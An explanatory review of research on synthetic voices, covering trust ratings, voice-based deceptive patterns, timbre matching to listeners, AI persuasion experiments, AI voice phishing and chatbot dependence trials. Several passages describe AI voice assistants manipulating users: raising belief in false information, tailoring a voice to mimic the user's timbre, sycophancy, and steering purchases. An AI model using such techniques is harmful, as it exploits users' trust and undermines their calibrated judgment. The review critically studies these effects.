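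But abandonment figures don't show whether people left because the voice annoyed them or because the advice was bad. If the advice was bad, changing the voice's pitch could restore trust that the adviser deserved to lose.

Yu and Levitan want their findings to help build agents that can "maximize the perception of trustworthiness", which they expect to increase the use of technologies that benefit society. This is a reasonable aim if the technology does benefit people.

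### Enjoyment and perceived security risk

A voice can also affect trust indirectly, by making an assistant more enjoyable. Andrew Chen, a business professor at the University of Kansas, and colleagues surveyed 277 users of AI voice assistants (KU News, *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, October 2026). They analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, a statistical method for estimating chains of relationships between them.

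People who found their assistant more humanlike also enjoyed it more. Those who enjoyed it more saw less of a security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Humanlike qualities did not reduce perceived risk directly, but were linked to it mainly through enjoyment. Chen also says that as people feel more comfortable, their sense of risk falls at an increasing rate.

According to Chen, users can't inspect the technology behind the voice, so they judge it by how it makes them feel. Chen says people come to trust a friendly voice and "forget about the security risk".

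A survey can't establish that the voice caused any of this. People who worry little about security may find it easier to enjoy an assistant. "Humanlike" covered appearance and personality as well as voice, and the users answered questions about assistants they knew instead of comparing voices. Still, if Chen is right about the cause, a company could make people less cautious just by making its assistant more pleasant.

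### What ratings of short clips leave out

Most of these clips last only a second or two. Listeners form a first impression very quickly, and their judgments of trustworthiness get stronger over roughly the first 0.8 seconds. Clip ratings measure these first impressions well, and such impressions matter when someone picks a voice from a menu or decides whether to hang up on a caller.

Ratings are a weaker guide to behaviour. Someone who rates a voice 6 out of 7 for trustworthiness after hearing it say that the shops are open has risked nothing, and may still want a second opinion before moving their savings. Most studies in the Essex review used only rating scales, but a few put people in situations closer to real decisions, including investment games in which they chose how much money to entrust to a virtual player.

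The clips also can't show whether trust is calibrated, because a question such as "How is your life at the moment?" is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

Hardly anyone has tested how long the effect of a voice lasts. In one simulated security screening, people answered a virtual interviewer in a higher-pitched voice when they trusted it more, but this link weakened as the interview went on. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues suggest this was because people had learned other things about the interviewer by then. Someone rating a two-second clip has little besides the voice to judge by, while a user who has spent a month with an assistant has seen many of its answers turn out right or wrong.

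## Experiments on whether a voice changes choices

Several teams have tested whether a voice changes decisions as well as ratings by giving people a choice and changing the voice while keeping the words the same or nearly so. Earlier research on human speakers gave them reason to expect an effect. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) ran four experiments in which people tried to persuade others by changing how they spoke. These changes helped persuade listeners, even though people often notice and resist persuasion in a speaker's words.

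### Two voices offering two meals

Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, asked whether voice quality could work as a deceptive pattern, an interface design that steers users towards choices they would not otherwise make. Many websites do this visually by giving the "Accept" and "Reject" buttons on a cookie notice different colours. The researchers believed they were the first to show that voices could be used to favour one option in the same way.

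The researchers used three American male voices. One was Joey, an older Amazon voice that joins together pieces of recorded speech. The other two came from TorToiSe, free software that generates speech with a neural network. In a listening test, 50 people found the neural voices easier to understand, more enjoyable and better suited to suggesting food.

Another 101 people heard four pairs of meals read aloud, such as grilled chicken with quinoa and grilled cod with wild rice, and picked the more appealing meal from each pair. For 28 of them, Joey read every meal. The other 73 heard Joey read one meal in each pair and a neural voice read the other. The researchers varied which meal got the neural voice so that a tastier dish couldn't explain the result.

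People chose the neural voices' meals more often than Joey's (p = 0.033). The effect was small to medium, with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. But the test assumes independent observations, and it seems to have counted each of the 73 people twice, once for their neural choices and once for their Joey choices. Each person's two counts always add up to four, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

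Besides differing in quality, Joey spoke more slowly than the neural voices, at 100 words a minute compared with 150 and 180, and with much less variation in pitch. People may have been avoiding a slow, flat voice more than following an attractive one.

Afterwards, participants rated how much seven factors had influenced them, including the ingredients, their familiarity with the cuisine and the way the assistant presented the meals. Presentation came last on average, but people who heard the neural voices rated it higher than the control group did, so some may have been partly aware of its effect. Dubiel and colleagues conclude that users may underestimate how much a voice affects them. This is plausible, but someone who says the ingredients mattered most could also be right, because with an effect of this size, choices still depend mostly on the food.

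### One faster word in a permission request

Most assistants use one voice at a time, so they can't present the preferred option in a better voice than the others. Sergeeva and Dubiel later worked with researchers in Germany to test a change within a single voice. Their study, *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025), used invented apps that asked people for personal data.

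In the first experiment, 343 people in the UK either read a request or heard a synthetic female voice speak it. They then rated how likely they were to accept on a slider from 0 to 100. The mildest version of one request asked for the user's fitness goals and gender, which would be deleted after the conversation. The most intrusive version asked for medical history, which would be kept for ten years and shared with companies worldwide.

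At the middle level of intrusiveness, people were less willing to accept the spoken request than the written one (p = 0.042 after correction for three comparisons). Acceptance did not differ significantly at the other two levels. So speech doesn't always make people more compliant, and here it may have made them more careful. Some participants who heard the more intrusive requests said they would have preferred text.

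In the second experiment, 594 people heard a fitness app's request, which ended with "Please choose Decline or Accept". The researchers sped up either "Decline" or "Accept" by 20%, or left both words unchanged. They expected the slower word to stand out and attract more choices, so a faster "Decline" would raise acceptance and a faster "Accept" would lower it.

| Intrusiveness of request | Accepted at normal speed | Accepted with faster "Decline" | Accepted with faster "Accept" |
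|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Medium | 39.7% | 44.3% | 55.8% |
| High | 25.0% | 31.8% | 23.3% |

The planned tests found no significant effect at any level. Acceptance of the medium request was 16 points higher with a faster "Accept", which was the largest difference and the opposite of what was predicted.

Leschanowsky and colleagues then saw that both altered versions tended to raise acceptance, so they combined them and compared them with normal speech. The odds of accepting were about 1.5 times as high with an altered word (p = 0.047), which would raise a 40% acceptance rate to 50%. This result is weak because they chose the comparison after seeing the data, and they advise caution themselves. Acceptance depended much more on what the app asked for than on how fast it said one word.

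The team picked a 20% change because it sounded natural but was noticeable when people compared clips. In the main experiment, participants rated the importance of the two words' speed at 3.16 out of 7 on average. People who had heard an altered word rated speed no more important than those who hadn't, and they were no less satisfied with their choice. But since the change had no reliable effect, we can't tell from these answers whether people would notice a manipulation that worked.

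### Tone, age and gender in shopping advice

Assistants that recommend products could use the whole character of a voice instead of a single word. In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Indiana University asked 335 people to imagine shopping with a voice assistant. Each person heard short reviews of six household products, all in the same type of synthetic voice, and rated how likely they were to buy each one.

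The voices sounded male or female and either 20 to 30 or 40 to 50 years old. The researchers also made voices meant to sound over 60 but dropped them because test listeners had trouble judging their age. Good reviews came in a positive or neutral tone, and bad reviews in a negative or neutral one.

Participants also rated how compelling and convincing the voice was. Middle-aged female voices scored 0.67 points lower than middle-aged male voices and 0.63 points lower than younger female voices. Both gaps are about 0.4 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. Pias and colleagues conclude that middle-aged men and younger women are the most persuasive speakers, but both comparisons involve middle-aged women, so the clearest finding is that listeners rated middle-aged female voices lower.

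A neutral tone was more persuasive than a negative one for bad reviews and about as persuasive as a positive one for good reviews. Some participants said a neutral voice seemed unbiased, and one suspected that an enthusiastic voice was meant to sell something.

The combination of age and gender had no significant direct effect on purchase intentions. The researchers found an indirect effect through mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable:

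voice → rated persuasiveness → intention to follow the advice

Each person heard a randomly chosen voice, so the first arrow probably shows cause and effect. The second is less certain, because participants rated the voice after saying whether they would buy the products. Someone who had already decided to follow the advice may then have called the voice convincing. The researchers did not test whether participants knew that the voice had influenced their answers.

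### The 2,027.6% increase

By far the largest reported effect comes from a study of Mandarin speech, *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). First, 24 people checked that the synthetic voices sounded as intended. For the main study, the team recruited 36 people through personal contacts, with an average age of 22.6. The participants used a mock website where a female voice helped them shop or answered factual questions.

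The researchers compared a neutral voice, similar to those of Chinese commercial assistants, with five manipulative ones. Each manipulative voice had a normal and an exaggerated version, so there were three levels of intensity, counting the neutral voice. In some tasks, people chose an option, and in others they gave ratings from 1 to 7. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the neutral voice and the second is for a manipulative version.

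| Voice | Intended delivery | Result when shopping | Result when answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Slow and low | Chose the target product: 2.9% to 61.7% | Chose the target information: 22.7% to 77.3% |
| Emotional | Varied pitch, strong feeling | Intention to buy: 3.12 to 3.76 | Trust in a claim: 4.97 to 5.20 |
| Friendly | Higher pitch, relaxed pauses | Intention to buy: 2.88 to 3.23 | Trust in a claim: 4.91 to 4.42 |
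| Urgent | Fast, short pauses | Intention to buy: 3.50 to 3.74 | Trust in a claim: 4.78 to 3.85 |
| Uncertain | Slow, frequent pauses | Trust when discouraging a return or bad review: 3.23 to 2.88 | Trust in a review: 4.52 to 4.67 |

The headline figure comes from the authoritative voice in the shopping task. With the neutral voice, 2.9% of choices went to the product the researchers wanted people to pick. The normal authoritative voice raised this to 35.3%, and the exaggerated one to 61.7%. A relative increase divides the change by the starting rate:

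(61.7 − 2.9) / 2.9 = 20.276, or 2,027.6%

In the question task, the same kind of voice raised the rate from 22.7% to 77.3%, a relative increase of 240.5%. The changes in the two tasks were almost the same size in percentage points, 58.8 for shopping and 54.6 for questions. The relative increase for shopping was eight times larger because its starting rate was so low.

A low starting rate also makes the percentage increase unstable. The three shopping rates are consistent with 1, 12 and 21 people out of 34. Going from 1 person to 21 is an increase of 2,000%, but if one more person had picked the target product with the neutral voice, the increase would have been 950%.

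The rate in the neutral condition is also oddly low. The paper illustrates the task with one target and two alternatives, and if people picked at random among three products, about 33% would choose the target. The normal authoritative voice only raised the rate to roughly that level. Something other than the voice, such as the product itself, may have made the target unpopular in the neutral condition. The 61.7% rate with the exaggerated voice is still well above chance.

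The team also made small adjustments to the texts to suit each voice, so some of the effect may come from the wording.

The question task is more worrying because the target information was false. People chose it much more often when the voice sounded authoritative, so the voice increased their trust in false information. Few other experiments on voices test this directly.

The ratings changed much less than the choices, and some went down. A friendly voice made people slightly more willing to buy but less willing to believe a factual claim, and one participant found it too casual for the subject. An urgent voice also made people less willing to believe claims. In the shopping task, it raised the intention to buy a little, but an exaggerated version reduced it to 3.24, below its starting level.

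A developer couldn't easily use these results to design a voice, because the voices' labels don't always match their measured sound. The normal friendly voice was supposed to have a higher pitch, but it averaged 225 Hz, compared with 248 Hz for the neutral voice. The urgent voice was supposed to be fast, but by the team's measure of speech rate it was slightly slower than the neutral one.

At the end, participants identified the type of voice correctly 76.1% of the time. A few had noticed the voice changing during the tasks, but they thought this was normal for shopping or news. Unlike the people choosing meals, who ranked presentation last, many of these participants said that tone had influenced them, and six said it often outweighed the content. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign that anyone suspected the voice was designed to manipulate their answers.

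### Voices that resemble the listener's

An authoritative or friendly voice is meant to work on most listeners, but a company could also fit a voice to one person. Hackney and colleagues found no advantage in matching a voice to the listener's personality. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, and her colleagues compared the sound of speakers' and listeners' voices in *Vocal similarity, timbre and persuasion in consumer-spokesperson interactions* (Journal of Marketing Research, 2026). They concluded that people are more easily persuaded by a voice whose timbre, its quality apart from pitch and loudness, is close to their own.

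**How to measure timbre.** Hyun, in *A Threat or a Promise?*, a 2023 dissertation with a chapter on the same subject, measured timbre with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a long-established tool in speech recognition. The usual calculation has four steps:

1. Software cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 25 thousandths of a second and measures how much energy each frame has at each frequency.
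2. It groups the frequencies into bands, narrow for low sounds and wide for high ones, because human hearing separates low sounds more finely. It then takes the logarithm of the energy in each band.
3. It condenses the pattern across the bands into a short list of numbers, often about 13.
4. It averages the lists from all the frames, which gives one list for the speaker.

If there are M bands and E_m is the energy in band m, the third step calculates each coefficient like this:

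c_n = Σ log(E_m) × cos(πn(m − ½) / M), summed over m = 1 to M

The first coefficient, c₁, is high when the low bands have more energy than the high ones. Later coefficients describe finer patterns. Keeping only the first few preserves the broad shape of the sound, which depends on the speaker's throat, mouth and nose, and discards most of the fine detail that carries pitch.

Two voices are similar if their lists of coefficients are close together. A simple measure is the straight-line distance, found by squaring the difference between each pair of coefficients, adding the squares and taking the square root. Suppose a listener's first three coefficients are (4, −2, 1), and two possible speakers have (3, −1, 1) and (0, 3, −2). The first speaker's distance from the listener is √(1 + 1 + 0), or about 1.4, and the second's is √(16 + 25 + 9), or about 7.1, so the first speaker's timbre is more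 similar to the listener's.

Hyun analyses voices using less than ten seconds of audio, according to the University of Cincinnati's *UC research*.

The team first studied more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, an American television series in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. A season has only around a hundred pitches, so the figure probably counts each pitch once for every investor who heard it. Entrepreneurs did better with investors whose voices were closer in timbre to their own.

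The study involved real money, but the voices were human. Nobody assigned them at random, so the result is a correlation. Hyun says in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) that the effect remained after the team controlled for gender and pitch. But two people who sound alike may also come from the same region or social background, and an investor may prefer an entrepreneur for that reason.

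The team then analysed more than 2,000 campaigns on Kickstarter, a website where people ask the public to fund their projects. It had recordings of the people making the pitches but not of potential backers, so it instead measured how close each speaker's voice was to an average voice.

This substitute makes mathematical sense. For straight-line distances, a speaker's average squared distance from a group of listeners has two parts:

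squared distance from the listeners' average voice + spread of the listeners' voices

The second part is the same for every speaker, so a speaker closer to the average is closer to the listeners overall, as long as the average represents them.

Campaigns with voices closer to average raised more money. The University of Cincinnati puts the gain at hundreds of dollars per contributor, which is surprisingly large for crowdfunding, where many people give small amounts. In the dissertation, which used 2,791 campaigns, Hyun found that the advantage shrank when Kickstarter's staff had endorsed a project. This suggests that people rely more on the voice when they have little other information.

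The Kickstarter result is also a correlation between human voices and funding, and it has more possible explanations than the *Shark Tank* one. People may find average voices pleasant or easy to follow, whether or not the voices resemble their own. Microphones and background music also affect MFCCs, so a professional recording could differ from an amateur one even if the speakers had identical voices. Manner of speaking may matter as well, since *Audio Mining* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) had already linked vocal tone in Kickstarter videos to funding.

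To better test cause and effect, the team ran four experiments in which people listened to advertisements. Participants trusted speakers more when the speaker's timbre was similar to their own. The university's account gives the direction of this effect but not its size. In the dissertation's five laboratory studies, some with human voices and some with AI voices, people trusted a similar voice more and were then more likely to accept its recommendation.

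The strength of this evidence depends on how the experiments paired voices with listeners. If everyone hears the same few speakers, listeners who sound like a speaker may also share that speaker's accent or age. Synthetic speech can avoid this problem because researchers can make a similar and a dissimilar voice for each participant and randomly assign which one the person hears.

Hyun's team measured similarity by computer and by asking listeners how similar a voice seemed. The dissertation reports that the two measures agreed and had similar effects. Listeners can therefore hear the resemblance when asked about it, though they may not think about it while listening to an advertisement.

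Even though many people dislike recordings of themselves, a voice similar to their own may influence them as a subtle cue, Hyun told Nautilus, perhaps because it suggests someone from their own group. The AI voices in the experiments didn't sound exactly like the participants. Hyun thinks a closer copy might seem creepy, especially if people learned that a company had made it on purpose. If so, persuasion would increase with similarity up to a point and then fall.

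How much a speaker sounds like the listener is unrelated to whether the speaker is right, so a similar voice can't help users tell good advice from bad.

A voice assistant could easily use this effect because it hears the user's voice in every conversation. A company could pick whichever of its existing voices is closest to the user's, or generate a new one partway between its standard voice and the user's. This would require only a few seconds of speech and existing software, though whether it would be manipulative depends on more than whether it works.

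### How far the results can be trusted

These studies make it likely that a voice can change some choices, especially when people have no strong preference and little other information. Dubiel and colleagues deliberately paired similar meals and did not expect an effect where people already clearly preferred one option. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar brands of soap is probably easier to sway than someone choosing a mortgage, though none of these experiments compared the two.

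The size of the effect is much less certain. In a study of 36 people, a difference usually has to be large to be statistically significant, and some differences look large by luck, so small studies that report an effect tend to overestimate it. The permission study, which had 594 participants and a plan published in advance, found no significant effect in its planned tests. But it changed the speed of one word, while the Mandarin study changed the whole voice, so the null result doesn't show that the Mandarin effect was a fluke.

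Most of the decisions were also hypothetical. Participants didn't eat the meals, buy the reviewed products or give medical records to the fitness app. People might be more careful with their own money, or less careful when they are busy and can't replay the recording. The *Shark Tank* and Kickstarter analyses involved real money, but the researchers did not control who heard which voice.

No two experiments tested the same voices on the same task, so none replicates another. Their results also don't support a general rule about which voice is effective. An authoritative voice was effective in Mandarin, but a friendly one helped with shopping tasks and hurt with factual ones. A faster "Accept" seemed to do the opposite of what its designers expected.

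A company could still use A/B tests to find out what works on its own customers. In the permission study, acceptance of the medium request rose from 39.7% to 44.3% when "Decline" was sped up, but with fewer than 200 people at that level, the researchers couldn't distinguish the increase from chance. A company with millions of users could detect a difference of that size, and its users would be making real decisions.

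## Persuasion in live conversations with speaking AI

In May and June 2025, about 4,300 American adults talked on the phone with an AI that tried to change their minds about government spending. Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, ran the experiment with colleagues there and at Purdue University, and PNAS published the results in 2026. Most earlier experiments on voices used fixed recordings, but this AI could ask questions and respond to the answers. The experiment therefore helps show how much a voice matters when an AI can also respond to people's arguments.

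*Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that recruited people through the survey company Verasight and aimed for a sample that resembled the adult population. Participants first answered whether spending on national defence does more harm or good, whether the government should increase or cut it, and whether it strengthens democracy. They answered the same three questions about aid to the poor. The researchers combined the answers on each topic into one attitude score. They then randomly assigned each person a topic and a male or female voice, balancing the groups by gender and political party.

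The calls lasted two to three minutes, according to the Russian newspaper Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026). Software transcribed the person's speech, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and one of 14 synthetic voices with various accents read it aloud. The AI asked for the person's position and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. Its prompt was the same for every voice. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, though the caller did not announce it.

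On average, people's attitudes moved towards the position the AI argued for. Male and female voices did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were. If the 4,300 participants were split evenly between the two, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.06 standard deviations, so a large advantage for either is unlikely. The study used 14 voices, and a different set might give a slightly different result.

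People changed their minds more about defence than about aid to the poor, and women changed theirs more than men did. The team could randomize the topic but not the listener's gender, so the second result doesn't show that being a woman makes someone easier to persuade.

Voice gender may still matter for some arguments. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary of the project, reports "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, and none for male voices. Век describes a small drop, found in an exploratory analysis, that needs further testing.

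### Voice features that the phone experiment left out

The experiment compared male-sounding and female-sounding voices. It did not test warmth, pace, loudness, confidence or similarity to the listener's voice. Some of these features help human speakers. Van Zant and Berger found that people who try to persuade with their voices tend to speak louder and vary their volume more. This makes them seem more confident without making them seem less sincere, even when listeners notice the attempt. *Whispers in Your Mind* (2026) reports that louder speech predicted more purchases by both new and existing customers in more than 8,000 phone calls by human salespeople in China.

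The largest test of AI voices suggests that their tone matters too. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five randomized field experiments with 123,946 sales calls by voice chatbots. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a coquettish one. The apparent age of the voice had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with tone. Plain statements also worked better than questions.

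No voice was best for everyone, because the effects varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday. A company that recorded these details could sell more by changing the voice from call to call. These were real customers, unlike the participants in most experiments on voices. The phone experiment's null result for gender is compatible with these findings, because gender alone made no difference in the sales calls either.

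### GPT-4o against human speakers in 2024

OpenAI tested how persuasive an AI could be in speech a year before Busby's team did. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that some red-teamers worried that false information would be more persuasive when spoken, especially with emotion or emphasis. The company surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Participants either listened to a recording of GPT-4o or a human, or had a conversation with one of them, and OpenAI measured how their hypothetical party preferences changed.

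GPT-4o's clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. The percentages in OpenAI's chart fit these ratios if the clips shifted opinion by 6.08% for the AI and 7.82% for humans, and the conversations by 5.74% and 8.85%, respectively. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen to 0.8%, and that of the AI clips was −0.72%, slightly in the wrong direction.

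On these figures, humans were more persuasive in conversation than in a recording, but GPT-4o was not. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o's voice "low" and that of its text "medium", just above the threshold. But it tested text with different methods and topics, so the ratings don't show that speaking made the model less persuasive. The voice test also compared AI with people, and an emotional delivery could make the model more persuasive even if people still outperformed it.

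GPT-4o has since been retired, and newer voices compare better with human ones. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a post on LessWrong, summarizes a study in which 4,100 people judged scam calls from humans and six AI voice models. Voices from Sesame and ElevenLabs matched the human callers in many of the tests, and for some AI calls, up to 36% of people would or might have fallen for the scam. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller, whether or not they thought it was an AI. This is partly circular, since someone ready to comply will probably describe the caller as persuasive.

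### A small test with GPT-5

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, tested a newer language model, GPT-5, in both text and speech. GPT-5 argued against people's views on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid." Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before, during and after the conversation. In the control group, the AI talked about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

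The 24 people in the audio group moved towards the AI's position significantly more than the control group did (p = 0.002). So did the 32 people who had a text conversation with the same number of turns. But the researchers compared each group only with the control group, which had nine people if the reported total of 171 includes everyone. With groups of 24 and 32, the difference between voice and text can be estimated only to within about half a standard deviation, which is too imprecise to show which persuades better.

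People in the audio group also saw a transcript on the screen, so even a larger version of this test would not isolate the effect of speech.

### Text experiments and the number of claims

Research on persuasion by text is much further along than research on speech. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed British adults' attitudes 41% more than a single written message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

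A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included world champion debaters and professional canvassers, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was more persuasive on average than every group, and none of the 275 laypeople and debaters beat its average.

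The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They also slowed one version of the AI to human speed and limited its messages to human length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Attitude change compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points less |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points less |
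| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points less |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. Facts seem to have mattered more than rapport. The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, while the unrestricted AI made about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they changed attitudes. People rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted AI for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them.

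Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had made things up was nearly unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Text readers' trust is therefore poorly calibrated even without a voice.

The AI also changed behaviour. Participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked with the AI gave about 15 pence more to Save the Children than those who had talked with professional fundraisers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that text chatbots can also steer people towards buying sponsored products.

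These effects fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no sign yet of superhuman persuasion outside experiments.

### Words against delivery

If an AI's persuasiveness comes mostly from the number of claims it makes, speech puts it at a disadvantage. One of the unrestricted AI's 294-word text messages would take about two minutes to say at 150 words a minute, which is most of a call in Busby's experiment. A speaking AI can't simply talk faster, because listeners in one test gave very fast synthetic speech the lowest trust ratings.

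An AI that talks on the phone is therefore more like the restricted AI than the unrestricted one. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as coached debaters, who changed attitudes by 9.7 points, and it used only about 350 words per conversation.

A recent experiment with spoken conversations also suggests that arguments matter a lot. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people in the UK, most of whom talked with GPT-4o about feminism for an average of ten minutes. The researchers did not instruct the model to persuade anyone. In one group it maintained that feminism has not gone far enough, in another that it has gone too far, and in a third it had no assigned position. A control group only recorded their own views.

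On a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"), the model assigned to argue "not far enough" moved people 0.96 points towards its position compared with the control group, while the model assigned to argue "too far" moved them 0.38 points towards its own. With no assigned position, the model still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". All the groups heard the same speech system, so the difference most likely came from what the model said. When talking to people who disagreed, the model addressed their reasons in 83% of conversations if it was arguing "not far enough", but in only 25% if it was arguing "too far", when it changed the subject more often. There may also be fewer good arguments for "too far".

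Frantzi and colleagues also checked the transcripts for sycophancy that spared people any real challenge. Participants found sycophantic conversations more persuasive, but these conversations did not change their opinions more. Only about one conversation in ten was free of sycophancy, which left few for comparison. Still, companies that tune voices on ratings have reason for caution, because a voice people call convincing may not be the one that changes their minds.

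Text experiments can't measure what a voice would add, so none of this shows that delivery is unimportant. A confident voice might make each claim more believable, and listeners can't reread a claim that went by too quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues expect some differences between text and speech, but they also cite research that found that video had only a small advantage over text for political messages.

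### The missing comparison of voice and text

None of these studies randomly assigned people to hear or read the same AI arguments in a conversation. Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing voice and text agents as sparse. The permission study by Leschanowsky and colleagues did randomize speech and text, but it used fixed requests that didn't change in response to the user.

In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, Modi Jain and Wang (2026) analysed 957 debates in which business students argued with an AI that took the opposite side. Students chose whether to speak or type, and the researchers measured the students' ideas, not whether they changed their minds. When students spoke, they used about 263 more words and covered a wider range of ideas. This would give an AI more to respond to, so its arguments would soon differ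 from those in a typed conversation.

A better experiment could avoid this by having every participant speak. Software would transcribe their words, and a language model would write each reply without knowing what form the participant would receive it in. The researchers would randomly assign each participant one of four kinds of reply.

| Reply | What a comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|
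| Text that appears at once | – |
| Text that appears at speaking speed | The effect of slower information |
| Plain synthetic voice, no transcript | The effect of hearing instead of reading |
| Voice tuned for trust, no transcript | The effect of tuning |

The replies would need the same length limit in every group. Researchers would measure attitudes before the conversation, immediately after it and a month later, and would have participants make at least one decision with real money.

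The number of people needed per group depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, *d*, in standard deviations:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The two constants give a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570 people per group, or roughly 6,300 in total, which is fewer than the 6,923 people Hackenburg's team tried to persuade.

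The most useful version of this experiment would also randomize whether the arguments were accurate or misleading, and correct the misleading ones afterwards. Testing whether tuning the voice makes both kinds equally more persuasive would take about four times as many people for the same precision. The tuned voice would improve people's calibration if it increased their belief in only the accurate arguments. If it increased belief in both equally, people would be trusting the voice regardless of whether it was right.

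## Trials of voice chatbots and emotional dependence

The persuasion experiments lasted minutes, but many people talk to the same assistant every day. Over weeks, its voice could affect how attached they become to it as well as how much they believe it. OpenAI noticed signs of attachment while testing GPT-4o's voice in 2024. AllSides' *This is our last day together* (2024) takes its title from what one user told the model. OpenAI warned of "emotional reliance" and thought an assistant that remembers details about a user and brings them up later could add to it, with "the potential for over-reliance and dependence".

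A remark like that could also be a joke or politeness. To find out whether people come to feel they need an assistant, researchers have to ask the same people more than once over a longer period.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day randomized trial of ChatGPT by a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trial and adds an analysis of how the public uses ChatGPT.

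The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study and earned $100. Each person received a ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day. They could also use it for longer and for anything they liked. Nearly 70% had never tried ChatGPT's voice mode before.

Each person got one of three chatbots at random:

- **Text.** The researchers switched Advanced Voice Mode off.
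- **Neutral voice.** Advanced Voice Mode had a more professional and emotionally distant personality than usual.
- **Engaging voice.** Advanced Voice Mode had a more engaging personality than usual.

Participants also got one of three kinds of task. Some had a personal topic each day, such as their most treasured memory. Others had a practical one, such as how to budget, and the rest could talk about whatever they wanted. This made nine conditions, with an average of 109 people each.

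The researchers created both personalities by changing the system prompt, which could alter the assistant's words as well as its delivery. The trial therefore compared two personas and can't isolate the effect of prosody. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to hear either Ember, which sounds male, or Sol, which sounds female, whereas ordinary users pick a voice they like.

Participants answered questionnaires on four outcomes, and the researchers averaged the answers to each one.

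| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, short form | 1–4 | Before the trial |
| Socializing with real people | Lubben Social Network Scale, short form | 0–5 | Before the trial |
| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale | 1–5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use, such as compulsive use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1–5 | End of week 1 |

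The last two outcomes were not measured before the trial. If a voice made people dependent within days, their first score would already include most of the effect, so the change from the first score to the last would not include that part.

### Two analyses of the same data

By the end, participants as a whole were less lonely but socialized less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

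In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues found that the effects of voice compared with text depended on how long people used the chatbot. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely, less emotionally dependent and less prone to problematic use than people with text. But with longer use, people with the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than text users.

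A regression can produce both results at once if it lets the effect of the voice vary with time:

final score = a + b × voice + c × time + d × voice × time + adjustments

Here *voice* is 1 for people with a given voice and 0 for people with text. *Time* is in standard deviations from the average, so an average user has a time of 0. The difference between voice and text is then b + d × time. If b were −0.1 and d were 0.1 for problematic use (invented numbers), a voice user with average time would score 0.1 points lower than a text user with the same time. The two would score the same at one standard deviation above average, and the voice user would score 0.1 points higher at two.

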